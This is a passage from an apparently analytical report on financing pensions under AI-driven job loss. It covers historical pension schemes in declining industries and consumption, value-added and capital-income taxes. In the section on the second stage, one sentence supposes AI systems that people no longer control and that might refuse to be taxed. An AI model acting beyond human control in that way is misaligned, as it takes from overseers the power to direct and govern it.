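Breakaway can happen even if further automation reduces output. If output in the example fell to 95, with 40 going to workers and 55 to owners, the owners would still save 22. An economy can therefore have enough money to keep replacing workers without becoming richer. Whether total labor income falls as companies add more AI depends on how easily AI replaces people, as in the other models.

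In Gasteiger and Prettner's model, young people's low savings eventually limit investment in the machines that compete with them. After breakaway, that limit would no longer apply, and automation could continue while a generation without wages owned none of the machines. The problem for future retirees would then be a lack of ownership rather than a shortage of capital. Companies that paid for their own expansion might also have less reason to sell new shares to pension funds.

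The unequal distribution of retirement accounts suggests that this model may describe saving in the United States better than one in which everyone saves the same share of their wages. But the model takes owners' saving rates as given and assumes that owners invest their savings in more automation. Owners might spend more as they became richer, or run short of customers if wages fell far enough.

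### Whether abundance would make saving pointless

In late October 2026, Elon Musk said that saving for the distant future was pointless because, within 10 to 20 years, AI and robots would create so much abundance that people would not need retirement savings (Terzo, 2026, in *Elon Musk, Worth More Than $900 Billion*). According to InternetUA's *Ілон Маск закликав не накопичувати гроші на старість* (2026), he had said in December 2025 that a "universal high income" would make saving unnecessary, in reply to an investor's post about government-seeded accounts for children. In January he gave the same advice on a podcast, on the condition that his forecasts about technology proved right.

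The abundance AI creates has to reach people who have neither wages nor capital. Very low prices could help them, but land and personal care might stay expensive. Varghese argues in *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?* that people's pay and their largest bills matter more than cheaper services. Suppose a retiree spends $3,000 a month, including $1,800 for rent and care. If AI cut the price of everything else by 80 percent, she would still need $2,040 a month.

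The other route is a guaranteed income, which depends on politics as much as on technology. No government has promised to pay everyone a high income from AI profits, and in the models above, output can rise while the young become poorer. Saving would be pointless only if the guaranteed income started before today's workers retired, lasted for the rest of their lives and was generous enough that extra money made little difference.

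If a 25-year-old takes Musk's advice and saves nothing for 20 years, the far end of his range, and abundance has not arrived by then, she would have to save about $18,300 a year from 45 to 65 to reach the $604,000 that saving $5,000 a year from age 25 would have given her. If she saved only $5,000 a year from 45, she would have $165,000 at 65. Spread over 25 years of retirement at a 2 percent real return, that provides about $700 a month, compared with almost $2,600 from $604,000. The rest of her income might be a Social Security check like the $2,095 a month in Terzo's example, if Congress prevented the cut due in 2032.

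If a worker saves $100,000 over 20 years and AI does bring abundance, she will have given up spending she could have enjoyed when young. That loss matters, particularly on a low income, and someone with high-interest debts would do better to pay them off first. But the saver would be comfortable anyway, and would still own assets that might buy the few things that remained scarce.

For a worker in her twenties, Musk's advice not to save for retirement is riskiest if AI takes her job and the gains go mostly to the owners of capital. Without wages, she could not make up the missing contributions later. In the models where automation hurts the young, returns on capital also rise sharply, so any money she had saved in her twenties would have grown more than usual.

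## Pension schemes in industries that lost most of their workers

Coal mining, railroads and farming have lost most of their workers since the Second World War, and in several countries they had their own pension schemes. These schemes are small-scale tests of what happens when a pension system loses most of its contributors but still has pensioners to support. Most of the pensions survived, usually because people outside the industry paid for them.

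### A royalty on each ton of coal

In 1946 American coal miners went on strike for a health and pension fund, and President Harry Truman seized the mines. His interior secretary then agreed with John L. Lewis, head of the United Mine Workers, that the mines would pay 5 cents into a fund for every ton of coal, as Woodrum and Rothman (1991) recount in *Proposals for Funding United Mine Workers of America Retiree Health Benefits*. The first pensioner, a 62-year-old from Wyoming, received $100 a month. By then this royalty had risen to 20 cents a ton, according to *Miners' Pension*, a newspaper item of the time, and it reached 40 cents in 1952.

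Companies paid the fund a royalty on each ton of coal, so one that replaced miners with machines owed as much as before if its output stayed the same. Southern Exposure's *The Rise and Fall of the UMW Fund* reports that the number of union miners fell from 400,000 in 1945 to 200,000 in 1955 and 90,000 in the early 1960s. National output of bituminous (soft) coal fell by only about 30 percent. If companies had paid the royalty on all of that coal, pay per miner would have had to triple for a levy on wages to hold up as well. But nonunion mines paid nothing, so the tonnage that supported the fund fell more than national output did.

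The royalty gave the fund's income some protection as machines replaced miners, but the fund still ran short because coal production had fallen and the royalty stayed at 40 cents while prices rose. On a single day in 1960, the fund withdrew health coverage from 35,000 miners who had been out of work for more than a year. Two years later it put its ten hospitals up for sale.

Pennsylvania's anthracite miners had a separate fund, also financed by a royalty on each ton. Anthracite is a hard coal used mainly to heat homes, and households were switching to oil and gas. Output fell from about 60 million tons in 1946 to less than 20 million in the early 1960s, so the royalty did not protect the miners' pensions. Pinola, a Pennsylvania judge, described a miner who retired in 1953 after 43 years on a pension of $100 a month, which the fund later reduced to $50 and then to $30. About 23,000 pensioned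 anthracite miners and widows sued the union over the royalties, according to Grim, the federal judge in their case.

The bituminous fund recovered after a reorganization. In 1974 the union and the coal companies moved everyone who retired before 1976 into a pension fund closed to later retirees. That fund was in serious financial difficulty in 1976, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama in *Caudle v. United Mine Workers of America* (1981). But the companies paid it $1.11 a ton under their 1984 contract, and by May 1987 it was projected to have enough money to pay all promised pensions without further contributions. Union membership had fallen from 144,000 in 1980 to about 73,000, according to Schiller and Bell's *Modification of Pension Fund Contributions during the Term of a Collective Agreement* (1988). By 1990 the fund had a surplus, and a federal commission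 supported using it to reduce deficits in the miners' health plans (GAO, *Coal Industry Retirees’ Health Benefits*).

This is good evidence that a levy on output can keep funding pensions after most of the workforce is gone. It helped that the fund was closed to new members, since the number of people it had to support could only fall.

### A pension plan funded by hours worked

Miners who retired in 1976 or later belonged to a second plan, which came to rely mainly on contributions for each hour that union miners worked. The plan's director reported in *Written Testimony of Lorraine Lewis* (2019) that those hours fell from about 160 million in 1984 to 25 million in 2004 and 4.6 million in 2018.

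| Year | Employer contributions | Pensions paid | Assets as a share of what the plan owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $65 million | $662 million | 93% |
| 2009 | $88 million | $662 million | 74% |
| 2014 | $105 million | $634 million | 71% |
| 2018 | $30 million | $614 million | 38% |

In 2008 the plan was in good shape even though it had lost more than four-fifths of its contribution hours. Contributions covered a tenth of the pensions, and investments supplied the rest. The financial crisis then cut the value of those investments while the plan had to keep selling them to pay retirees. Younger plans can rebuild after a crash from new contributions, but this one had too few working miners to do that. To cover the pensions paid in 2018, employers would have had to contribute $133 for every hour worked. Lewis estimated that the plan would otherwise need an investment return of at least 24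 percent a year.

American companies that leave an underfunded plan of this kind normally owe it a share of the shortfall. But several large coal companies went bankrupt between 2012 and 2018, and courts released them from most of this debt. The plan billed departing companies for $4.29 billion and expected to collect $160.5 million, less than 4 percent. In at least two cases, buyers acquired the company's assets free of any pension debt, so they could keep producing coal without owing the retired miners anything.

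By 2019 the plan had about 2,000 working miners and 81,500 pensioners, who received $596 a month on average. It had already frozen pensions and closed to new members, and it expected to run out of money in its 2022–2023 plan year. The federal pension insurer would then have paid reduced benefits. The Heritage Foundation's *The Miners Pension Protection Act* calculated that a retiree with an average monthly pension of $530 would have lost $50 of it, while one with 30 years of work and a monthly pension of $2,020 would have lost $950.

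Congress prevented this in December 2019 with a law that pays Treasury money into the plan. The U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Miners Act of 2019* made the transfers conditional on the remaining employers maintaining their contribution rates. Retirees continued to receive about $600 a month, according to the Pension Rights Center's *Rescue of miners’ pensions gives hope to musicians, truck drivers*.

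Critics objected that taxpayers with no connection to coal would pay. *6 Things Every American Should Know About Congress’ Bailout*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that the rescue favored one union's plan and would encourage other plans to be reckless. Congress later extended aid to more plans. Under a 2021 law, 122 plans that cover workers from several employers had received nearly $73 billion by June 2025, according to Milliman's *Multiemployer Pension Funding Study* (2025).

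Responsibility for the miners' health benefits spread in a similar way, from unionized mines to the wider coal industry and then to taxpayers. According to the U.S. Treasury, a federal commission concluded in 1990 that bargaining between the union and its remaining employers could not solve the funds' problems. In 1992 Congress required companies that had once employed the retirees to contribute, and added interest from a mine cleanup fund that coal operators pay fees into. In 2006 it allowed the Treasury to supplement that money.

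### Railroads and Social Security

American railroads employed about 1.7 million people at the end of the Second World War and about 206,000 by the end of the 2010s. They now carry roughly twice as much freight, in ton-miles, as at the wartime peak. Railroads are a closer parallel to AI-driven displacement than coal is, because their output grew while employment collapsed.

Railroad workers have their own federal pension system. Its first tier resembles Social Security and its second a company pension. Beneficiaries have outnumbered workers since 1961, and by 2015 there were 2.7 for each worker, according to the GAO, the audit office of Congress.

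Social Security covers much of the gap through a yearly settlement called the financial interchange. Officials calculate how much more Social Security would have collected in payroll and income taxes, and how much more it would have paid in benefits, if it had always covered railroad workers. If the additional benefits exceed the additional taxes, Social Security pays the difference to the railroad system. For example, if the additional taxes were $3 billion and the additional benefits were $7 billion, the transfer would be $4 billion. With many workers and few retirees, the railroad system would owe Social Security instead.

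Social Security has transferred money to the railroad retirement system every year since 1958. The Railroad Retirement Board attributes these transfers partly to falling employment, which reduced the taxes used to calculate them long before it reduced the benefits. Congress had also raised Social Security benefits immediately but delayed the tax increases to pay for them. In 2016 the transfer was $4.1 billion, almost a third of the $12.4 billion the railroad system paid in retirement and disability benefits.

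The interchange treats railroad workers as if they had always belonged to the national system, so it shares risk rather than providing a bailout. It also kept pensions fairly generous. The Congressional Research Service's *Railroad Retirement Board* (2020) reports benefits of nearly $12.7 billion for about 540,000 people in 2018, or roughly $1,960 a month each.

The industry itself pays a lot. In 2025, employers paid 13.1 percent of earnings into the second tier and workers paid 4.9 percent, on earnings up to $130,800, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). For a worker earning $100,000, that is $18,000 on top of the $12,400 that would be due under Social Security. Railroads can afford such rates partly because each worker moves so much freight. The second tier also has an investment fund that, unlike Social Security's trust funds, owns shares.

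### German miners and farmers

The German miners' pension scheme has lost almost nine-tenths of its contributors since 1993. The Bundesamt für Soziale Sicherung's *Ausgleichszahlungen zwischen allg. RV und KnRV* (2026) lists the transfers to the scheme from the general pension insurance, which covers most German employees. The same office's *Bundeszuschüsse an die Rentenversicherung* (2026) lists the payments from the federal budget.

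| Year | Insured miners | Net transfer from general pension insurance | Federal payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 333,703 | €3.4 billion | €6.6 billion |
| 2005 | 124,825 | €6.6 billion | €6.8 billion |
| 2015 | 59,978 | €8.9 billion | €5.3 billion |
| 2025 | 35,679 | €12.9 billion | €4.7 billion |

Most of the transfer from the general insurance, about €9.2 billion in 2025, reimburses the miners' scheme for pension rights that people earned in other jobs, so it is not a subsidy. The remaining €3.7 billion compensates the scheme for lost contributors. German law sets that amount by multiplying the fall in insured miners since January 1991 by average earnings and by the general contribution rate. It roughly equals what 400,000 more miners would contribute if they earned the average wage.

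This formula replaces missing contributions automatically, which makes sense as long as the workers have moved elsewhere. A miner's daughter who becomes a nurse pays into the general insurance, which passes an equivalent amount to the miners' scheme. The federal government covers any remaining deficit, so the scheme has not had to cut pensions as the American anthracite fund did. A year of average earnings in the miners' scheme still adds about €57 to the monthly pension, a third more than the €42.52 it adds in the general scheme.

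German farmers' pensions depend even more on the federal budget. Their scheme had 146,000 contributors and paid 505,000 pensions in mid-2025, according to the federal government (Bundesregierung, 2025). Four years earlier, it had 170,000 contributors and paid 560,000 pensions. Farmers pay a flat contribution, which was €312 a month in 2025, with a discount for those on low incomes. Contributions raised €534 million in 2024, and the government added €2.36 billion, or 81 percent of the scheme's spending.

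The average old-age pension is €571 a month for farmers and €392 for their spouses. Lawmakers kept these amounts low because they expected retired farmers to live partly on private savings or on support from whoever took over the farm.

The government expects the number of contributors to fall by about 43,000 between 2025 and 2035, but its central projection still shows contribution revenue rising slightly. This is because the flat contribution is tied to wages and to the contribution rate in the general pension insurance. Faster wage growth also raises the cost to taxpayers, with the federal payment reaching €2.81 billion in 2035 if wages grow fast and €2.45 billion if they grow slowly. Pensions rise with wages outside farming, while the few remaining farmers add little revenue. A national scheme that had lost most of its contributors but still linked pensions to average wages would also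 need more tax money when wages grew faster.

### French transfers between occupations

Since the 1970s, France has made those of its many occupational pension schemes with plenty of contributors help the others. The calculation uses a standard pension, so a scheme can't get more help by promising more. Suppose the standard pension is €10,000 a year. One scheme has 100 contributors and another has 10, and each has 40 pensioners. Together, their pensions cost €800,000 a year, or about €7,270 per contributor. The larger scheme keeps enough for its own pensioners and transfers about €327,000 to the smaller one.

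If the larger scheme then loses half of its contributors, each remaining contributor in either scheme has to pay €13,330, an increase of 83 percent. The arrangement spreads the cost of decline in one occupation, but it depends on other occupations not declining too. The Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, has described how poorly designed transfers put one paying scheme, the fund for local government and hospital staff, in difficulty.

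French farmers also have far too few contributors for their pensioners. Both groups shrank between 2000 and 2024, according to MSA (2026), which runs the farmers' social insurance. The state directly supports several other schemes, including those for miners and railway workers, and calls this national solidarity. It budgeted more than €6 billion for them in 2024, according to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house. The subsidy for the railway scheme equals 60 percent of the scheme's spending, according to a later Assemblée report.

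Since January 2025, France's general scheme for private-sector employees has had to cover any remaining deficits in the schemes for miners, railway workers and several other groups, according to the Assemblée nationale. This is reasonable because new railway staff have joined the general scheme since 2020, so it collects the contributions that would previously have paid for retired railway workers.

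### Paying dockworkers for the right to mechanize

On the US West Coast, employers paid some of the costs of mechanization in advance. Dockworkers had won rules that limited how much cargo a crane could lift at once and required employers to use large work crews. Under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), their union gave up many of these rules, so employers could introduce labor-saving machines and no longer had to hire men they did not need.

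In return, the employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a joint fund, which already held $1.5 million. The fund guaranteed longshoremen a minimum number of paid hours a week if the new methods reduced their work, and it paid for benefits such as early pensions. The union and employers could also jointly make older men retire early, with the industry paying for it instead of the state.

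The agreement limited employers' costs. If the $5 million a year was not enough, the fund would reduce all benefits in proportion. The wage guarantee did not apply when work fell because of an economic downturn. It also covered only men already fully registered in 1960, so casual workers and young people who might otherwise have become longshoremen got nothing from it.

The West Coast longshoremen's pension plan is now in far better condition than the coal miners' plan was. Employers fund it entirely, and it has had enough assets to cover the benefits it has promised since 2019, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract*. It pays $39.1 million a month to 9,392 people, or about $4,160 each, seven times the average miner's pension in 2019.

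The 1960 agreement only partly explains this outcome. Container shipping greatly increased the cargo that West Coast ports could handle, and the longshoremen's union remained strong enough to claim part of the gains in later contracts. But the case shows that employers can pay for the pensions of a shrinking workforce when their business is growing and they need the workers' consent. Most office workers have no comparable power to stop an employer from using AI.

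### When there is no outside payer

Outsiders could rescue these schemes cheaply because the industries were small. In 2025 the German government's payments to the miners' and farmers' schemes, together with the general insurance's compensation for lost miners, came to about a quarter of 1 percent of GDP. If AI displaced workers in most industries at once, there would be no larger group of wage earners elsewhere to pay for their pensions. This is the main reason the survival of these schemes' pensions offers little reassurance about general displacement.

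The cost to the remaining workers would also rise faster and faster as more jobs disappeared. In the earlier example, contributions start at 20 percent of wages and pensions keep up with average wages. The table shows the contribution rate the remaining workers would have to pay to cover the whole loss.

| Jobs lost across the economy | Required contribution rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 20.2% |
| 10% | 22.2% |
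| 30% | 28.6% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 80% | 100% |

Losing an industry with 1 percent of all jobs barely affects a national pension system, even if none of its workers ever work again. In most of the historical cases the burden was even smaller, because many displaced workers, and the young people who would once have replaced them, found jobs elsewhere and paid contributions there. The railroad interchange and the German miners' formula both rely on those contributions. If workers were displaced across the whole economy, the lost contributions would not reappear in another scheme. The Treasury took over for the coal miners, but it could not fully do so in this case, because under present tax law most federal revenue also comes from taxing labor.

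Rising output could replace the outside payer if the state could collect enough of it. In the worked example with 30 percent job losses, GDP grows by 81 percent in 20 years, the pension gap reaches 5.4 and capital income grows from 50 to 117. A levy of 4.6 percent on capital income would fill the gap. If the state also paid each displaced worker 40 percent of the average wage, the levy would need to be about 14 percent. That would take roughly a quarter of the increase in capital income and still leave capital owners much richer than before.

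The required levy would be the same if output did not grow, because wages and pensions would be lower too. But capital income would then rise only from 50 to 65, and the levy would take 60 percent of the increase. Growth makes it much easier to compensate everyone and still leave owners with a large gain, which probably affects whether they accept the tax.

These figures count all capital income as taxable, including money that companies need to replace worn-out equipment, so the actual tax rates would have to be higher. Output can also escape a levy, as it did in the coal industry when production moved to nonunion mines that owed nothing to the fund. Bankruptcy courts also canceled most of what the failed coal companies owed. A nationwide levy on value added would be harder to avoid than a contract with some producers, but companies could still move profits or production abroad.

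The legal basis of a pension also matters. The German schemes are entitled by law to federal money, so their pensioners did not have to wait for a rescue. American coal miners had only their employers' promises and a limited federal guarantee, and Congress acted when their plan was about three years from running out of money.

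## Financing pensions from consumption, value added or capital income

If wages shrank as a share of the economy, a government could protect pensions by taxing something else, mainly consumption, value added or capital income. Governments already tax all three, and a few have used these taxes to replace part of their payroll contributions.

### What each tax reaches

People pay a consumption tax when they buy goods and services. The most common form is value-added tax (VAT), which each business charges on its sales and passes on to the government after deducting the VAT it has paid to suppliers. Unlike a payroll tax, a consumption tax applies to the spending of shareholders and pensioners. It covers imports but not exports, and it does not apply to income that people save.

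Unlike a tax on consumption, a levy on value added applies to companies in the country where they produce. A company's value added is its sales minus what it buys from other companies, which equals the sum of its wages, profits, interest, rent and depreciation (the wear on its equipment). If a company replaces a clerk who earns €40,000 with software that costs almost nothing, and keeps the savings as profit, its payroll shrinks by €40,000 but its value added stays almost the same. Some versions of the levy exclude depreciation, so that companies don't pay the levy on money they need to replace old equipment.

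A tax on capital income applies to companies' profits or to the dividends, interest, rent and capital gains that people receive. A general contribution on household income covers both pay and capital income.

The table shows the rate at which each tax would raise 5 percent of GDP, roughly what the payroll tax raises for US Social Security. The rates are calculated assuming that workers spend 90 percent of their income and owners of capital 44 percent, that depreciation is 15 percent of GDP, and that 60 percent of capital income reaches households while companies keep the rest.

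| What the government taxes | Size (% of GDP), labor share 50% | Rate needed | Size (% of GDP), labor share 35% | Rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor income | 50 | 10.0% | 35 | 14.3% |
| Consumption | 67 | 7.5% | 60 | 8.3% |
| Value added, with depreciation | 100 | 5.0% | 100 | 5.0% |
| Value added, without depreciation | 85 | 5.9% | 85 | 5.9% |
| Household income from work and capital | 80 | 6.3% | 74 | 6.8% |
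| Capital income, without depreciation | 35 | 14.3% | 50 | 10.0% |

A levy on value added is in effect a tax on wages and capital income at the same rate, so its revenue does not change when income shifts from wages to capital. A consumption tax would need a slightly higher rate after the labor share fell, because capital owners save more of their income than workers. Actual rates would have to be higher than these, since people and companies try to avoid taxes and most countries exempt some goods from VAT.

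The difference between VAT and a levy on value added matters most when the AI comes from abroad. Suppose an Austrian furniture maker that sells only in Austria replaces bookkeepers who cost €300,000 a year with a Californian AI service that costs €100,000. It keeps its prices the same, so its profit rises by €200,000. A 10 percent payroll tax would raise €30,000 less. A 5 percent levy on value added would raise €5,000 less, because the €100,000 paid to the foreign supplier no longer counts as value added in Austria. VAT revenue would stay the same, because customers still pay VAT on the full price of the furniture.

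### Consumption taxes in place of labor taxes

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, analyze how taxation should change in two stages if machines become able to do almost all work. In the first stage, labor income shrinks but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Korinek and Lockwood derive a limit on what a government could then raise from labor:

maximum revenue as a share of GDP = labor share ÷ (1 + e × labor share)

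Here e measures how much less people work when their take-home pay falls. If e is 0.5, a government could raise at most 40 percent of GDP from labor when the labor share is 50 percent, 30 percent when it is 35 percent, and less than 10 percent when it is 10 percent. Raising that much would require tax rates of 80 percent or more. American federal, state and local governments together collect about 25 percent of GDP, and labor taxes alone could not raise that much once the labor share fell below about 29 percent. Pensions cost far less than that, but taxes on the same wages also have to fund other public spending.

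Korinek and Lockwood recommend shifting to consumption taxes, mainly because these don't discourage saving. Suppose a woman has $100 and can earn 10 percent by investing it for a year. With a 25 percent consumption tax, her money buys goods worth $80 now or $88 next year, so waiting still earns her 10 percent. A 20 percent tax on capital income would instead reduce her return to 8 percent.

The consumption tax also takes a fifth of the buying power of existing wealth. This lets a government tax the owners of capital without a separate wealth tax, but it also taxes retirees who paid payroll tax throughout their careers and now live on savings. A pension that rises with consumer prices would compensate them for part of the price increase, but a 401(k) balance would not.

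Korinek and Lockwood estimate that replacing all American taxes with a uniform consumption tax would require a rate of 37.5 percent. A rate that high would give people more reason to buy on the black market or do things for themselves instead of paying for them. If such problems limited the consumption tax, Korinek and Lockwood would accept some taxation of ordinary investment returns as a second-best way to redistribute income.

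Matthew Weinzierl of Harvard Business School thinks a shift to consumption taxes would be less of a break with the present than Korinek and Lockwood suggest. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), he points out that VAT is already common in rich countries and that the US income tax exempts many forms of saving, so for most households it already resembles a consumption tax. He is more concerned about what displaced workers would do. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the government returns the revenue as an equal payment to everyone, whereas Weinzierl suggests using it to subsidize work, including meaningful work that pays little today. His approach would suit contributory pensions better, because people in subsidized jobs could keep building up pension rights.

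### If displaced people spend less

Consumption tax revenue would shrink as people lose their wages and buy less, as critics of these taxes expect, but it would fall much less than payroll tax revenue. In the table, 15 percent of GDP moves from workers to owners. Labor income falls by 30 percent, but consumption falls by only about 10 percent because owners spend part of what they gain. Even if they spent just a fifth of the gain, consumption would fall by about 16 percent. Pensions and benefits paid from the tax would also support consumption, since most recipients spend nearly all of the money.

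The burden on poor people is a more serious problem. A displaced worker living on benefits spends everything and pays the tax on all of it, while a rich shareholder pays it on a small part of a large income. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) suggests taxing each person's income minus net saving, with higher rates for people who consume more. That would be fairer than VAT, but tax offices would have to track both income and saving, making it at least as complicated as an income tax. A simpler solution is to keep VAT and raise benefits and low pensions to offset the burden on poor people.

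### When people consume too little of the output

In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, AI systems produce most of the output and use much of it, for example to build data centers and power plants. Human consumption is then too small a part of the economy to fund the state. This could happen even with AI systems under human control, if a few owners already had everything they wanted and reinvested almost all of their profits.

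Korinek and Lockwood compare the government's problem to harvesting a growing tree. If the government takes too much AI capital now, less will be left to grow and be taxed later. In their basic model, the best yearly tax rate on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4 percent. Suppose AI capital worth 100 grows to 120 in a year. The government takes 4.8 for people to consume, and 115.2 remains to grow further. If people are less willing to postpone consumption, rapid growth justifies a higher rate now, which reaches 11 percent in one example.

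Weinzierl doubts that the second stage calls for such a radical change. If people still controlled AI, he thinks governments could tax its owners, as they already tax dividends and corporate profits. Economic theory often gives reasons not to tax capital, but he argues that capital taxes help people accept the economic system as legitimate. He also asks why an AI that people did not control would let them tax it, which is a good reason not to plan a pension system around this stage. But human owners reinvesting their profits is a nearer possibility, and a government could respond by taxing profits before companies reinvested them.

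### Robots, computing power and AI tokens

Proposals to tax AI directly differ in whether they tax things people consume or tools businesses use. Korinek and Lockwood support taxing what people consume from the start, but would mostly not tax business tools until AI systems absorbed much of the economy's output.

| Proposed tax | What it applies to | Korinek and Lockwood's view |
|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | Owning or operating robots | Avoid in the first stage, because it discourages investment |
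| Compute tax | Computing hardware and capacity | Avoid in the first stage, for the same reason |
| Token tax | The text and other output that AI generates | Useful if it applies only to consumers |
| Tax on robot or digital services | Services such as robotic cleaning or AI assistants | Useful if it applies only to consumers |

A tax on business use of AI would make the resulting products more expensive at each stage of production. If a tractor maker, a farmer and a bakery all paid a tax on AI tokens, the price of bread would include the tax three times. Korinek and Lockwood liken a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution." Their one argument for taxing robots early is that it could lead companies to develop machines that help workers instead of replacing them. This would stop working once human labor had lost most of its value.

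A tax on AI tokens that applied only to consumers would raise little if companies were the main users of AI. An accounting firm that replaced its staff with AI, for example, would not pay it. VAT on everything people buy would cover the firm's output whether people or machines produced it, so a special AI tax seems a poor substitute for a broad consumption tax.

US taxes already favor machines over workers. ITEP (2026), a tax research group in Washington, points out that a company can generally deduct a $500,000 machine from its taxable profit at once, but deducts $500,000 of wages paid over ten years only as it pays them. This comparison overstates the advantage, because the company also keeps the wage money until it pays it out. The payroll tax, which doesn't apply to machines, makes a bigger difference. Including Medicare, it adds up to $76,500 over ten years on a $50,000 salary. Replacing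 the payroll tax with a consumption tax would remove this advantage without penalizing investment.

### Taxing unusually high returns

An economic rent is the part of a return above the minimum that investors need to make an investment. Suppose investors would build a data center for a 7 percent return but expect 20 percent because they control one of the few available power connections. A tax on the additional 13 points would not stop them from building it. Korinek and Lockwood list land, radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare minerals, unique datasets and monopoly profits as possible sources of rents. They expect taxing rents to become more valuable as capital's share of income grows.

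One method is to let companies deduct investments immediately, deny them deductions for interest and refund tax on losses. With a 30 percent tax, the government in effect contributes $30 of a $100 investment. If the project brings in $107 after a year, the government gets $32.10, which is what its $30 would have earned at the normal 7 percent return. If the project brings in $120, the government gets $36. The additional $3.90 is its share of the rent, the $13 the project earned above the normal return.

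Rents are hard to distinguish from rewards for risk. A company that earned 20 percent on one successful AI product may have lost money on several others. A government that taxed the success but did not refund tax on the losses would discourage such investments. Revenue from taxing rents could also be small if rival suppliers sold AI at cost, as in two of RAND's scenarios.

### The German and Austrian "machine contribution"

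Germany and Austria have debated a levy on value added for decades without introducing one. Interest grew in the late 1970s, when labor's share of income began to fall in both countries. In 1979 the German labor minister, Herbert Ehrenberg, proposed changing how the country financed pensions, according to the German parliament's research service, Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. Both critics and supporters came to call the idea a machine tax. Scherf explains in *Die beschäftigungspolitische und fiskalische Problematik der Arbeitgeberbeiträge zur Rentenversicherung* that supporters feared contributions on wages would push companies to automate and so increase unemployment.

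Alfred Dallinger, Austria's social affairs minister, took up the idea in 1983. Austrian proposals would replace some or all of employers' contributions but leave workers' own contributions on wages, to preserve the link with their benefits. Because value added is much larger than payroll, the levy could raise the same amount at a lower rate, as the estimates collected by Schratzenstaller, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *Die Wertschöpfungsabgabe als alternatives Instrument zur Finanzierung der sozialen Sicherung*, show:

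| Employer payments to be replaced | Rate on wages | Rate on value added |
|---|---|---|
| Pension contributions (1976 data) | 8.75% | 4.75% |
| Contributions to the family benefits fund (1997 study) | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| All social contributions and payroll taxes (2005 data) | 29.3% | 11.6% |

One study finds that if Austria had fully switched from wage-based charges to a levy on value added in 2000, the levy would have raised €900 million more than the existing charges by 2005, because value added grew by 23 percent and wages by only 16 percent. But the levy would have cost energy companies about a third of their operating surplus. Farms, banks and insurers would also have paid more, while construction firms and hotels would have paid less.

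*Die Wertschöpfungsabgabe bremst Investitionen und Wohlstand* (Berger, Strohner and Thomas, 2017) simulated moving €1 billion a year of Austrian payroll charges onto profits and interest. In the simulation, investment was 1 percent lower in the second year and 0.7 percent lower in the long run. Employment was 0.1 percent higher at first, but that gain disappeared, and GDP ended up 0.24 percent lower. For Austria at the time, that would have been a loss of almost €900 million a year, nearly as much as the amount shifted.

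The estimated harm is large, but results from other models are mixed. Schratzenstaller and colleagues mention a German simulation from 1985 that found long-run harm and one from 2000 that found small gains in employment. Berger and colleagues also compare the levy with a future in which wages hold up, so they estimate its harm for a case where AI does not reduce the labor share. Their estimate leaves out what pensions would gain from the levy if AI did reduce it.

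The German labor ministry returned to the idea of a value-added levy in 2015 and 2016, during a public consultation on digital work. A study it commissioned projected that the levy would create jobs in the short run but might weaken investment and growth later. In another study, Huchzermeier and Rürup found that the overall effects could be positive and called the levy an option if digitalization destroyed many jobs. The ministry said in 2025 that it knew of no important new findings since then, according to *Wertschöpfungsabgabe im Kontext der Sozialversicherungssysteme* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2025).

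Germany has already moved part of its pension financing to consumption by putting more tax money into the system, without creating a new kind of levy. In 1998 it raised VAT from 15 to 16 percent to pay for a larger federal pension subsidy, and the next year it introduced an energy tax that helped lower the pension contribution rate. By 2005, taxes supplied 24.5 percent of the pension insurance's revenue.

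### Italy's regional tax on production

Italy has a levy on value added, the regional tax on productive activities (IRAP), which in 1998 replaced several other taxes, including employers' health contributions. Companies paid it on the sum of their profits, interest payments and staff costs. In the early 2010s it raised roughly 2 percent of GDP a year, most of it for regional health services.

An Italian bank challenged IRAP in a case that could have ended the tax. It demanded a refund because EU law forbids member states from adding a second tax that works like VAT. Schratzenstaller and colleagues explain that the European Court of Justice rejected this argument in 2006 because IRAP was not proportional to the price of each sale and was not designed to be passed on to consumers. Other EU countries could therefore probably introduce a similar levy.

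Domestic politics did more to weaken IRAP. Because companies could not deduct staff costs, they could owe the tax even in years when they made a loss, and employers attacked it as a tax on jobs. Since 2015 companies have been able to deduct the pay of permanent employees, and since 2022 self-employed individuals have been exempt. These changes reduced revenue and turned IRAP largely into a tax on profits and interest. If AI now raised the capital share, IRAP revenue would probably grow faster than GDP, but it is less stable now that the tax no longer covers all value added.

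### France's general social contribution

France made the largest move away from payroll contributions in 1991, when it introduced a general social contribution, the CSG, on almost all household income. The CSG covers wages, pensions, unemployment benefits, rents, interest, dividends and capital gains. The rate started at 1.1 percent. Later governments raised it in steps and in return lowered or abolished workers' contributions, mostly for health insurance.

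The CSG now brings in more than the French income tax. Its revenue grew from €96.2 billion in 2016 to €147.3 billion in 2023, according to Fondation iFRAP (2025), a French think tank. The 2023 figure is a little over 5 percent of GDP, about the amount in the table at the start of this section. Part of the increase came in 2018, when the government raised the rate on wages by 1.7 percentage points. Taxes as a whole grew from 32 percent of French social security revenue in 2017 to 37.5 percent in 2019, according to UNJF, which publishes online law courses.

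Most of the CSG still comes from wages and pensions. Guedj, Simion and colleagues, in *Amendement N° AS24*, estimated that raising the rate on capital income by 1.9 points would bring in €3.8 billion, or €2 billion a point. Lucas-Lundy, Rousseau and colleagues, in *Amendement N° AS904*, expected only €3 billion from a 2.8-point increase, or about €1.1 billion a point. At a rate of 9.2 percent, these estimates imply that capital income supplied between €10 billion and €18 billion, roughly a tenth of all CSG revenue. The CSG does not tax profits that companies retain, so it would lose revenue if wages fell and companies reinvested most of the gains.

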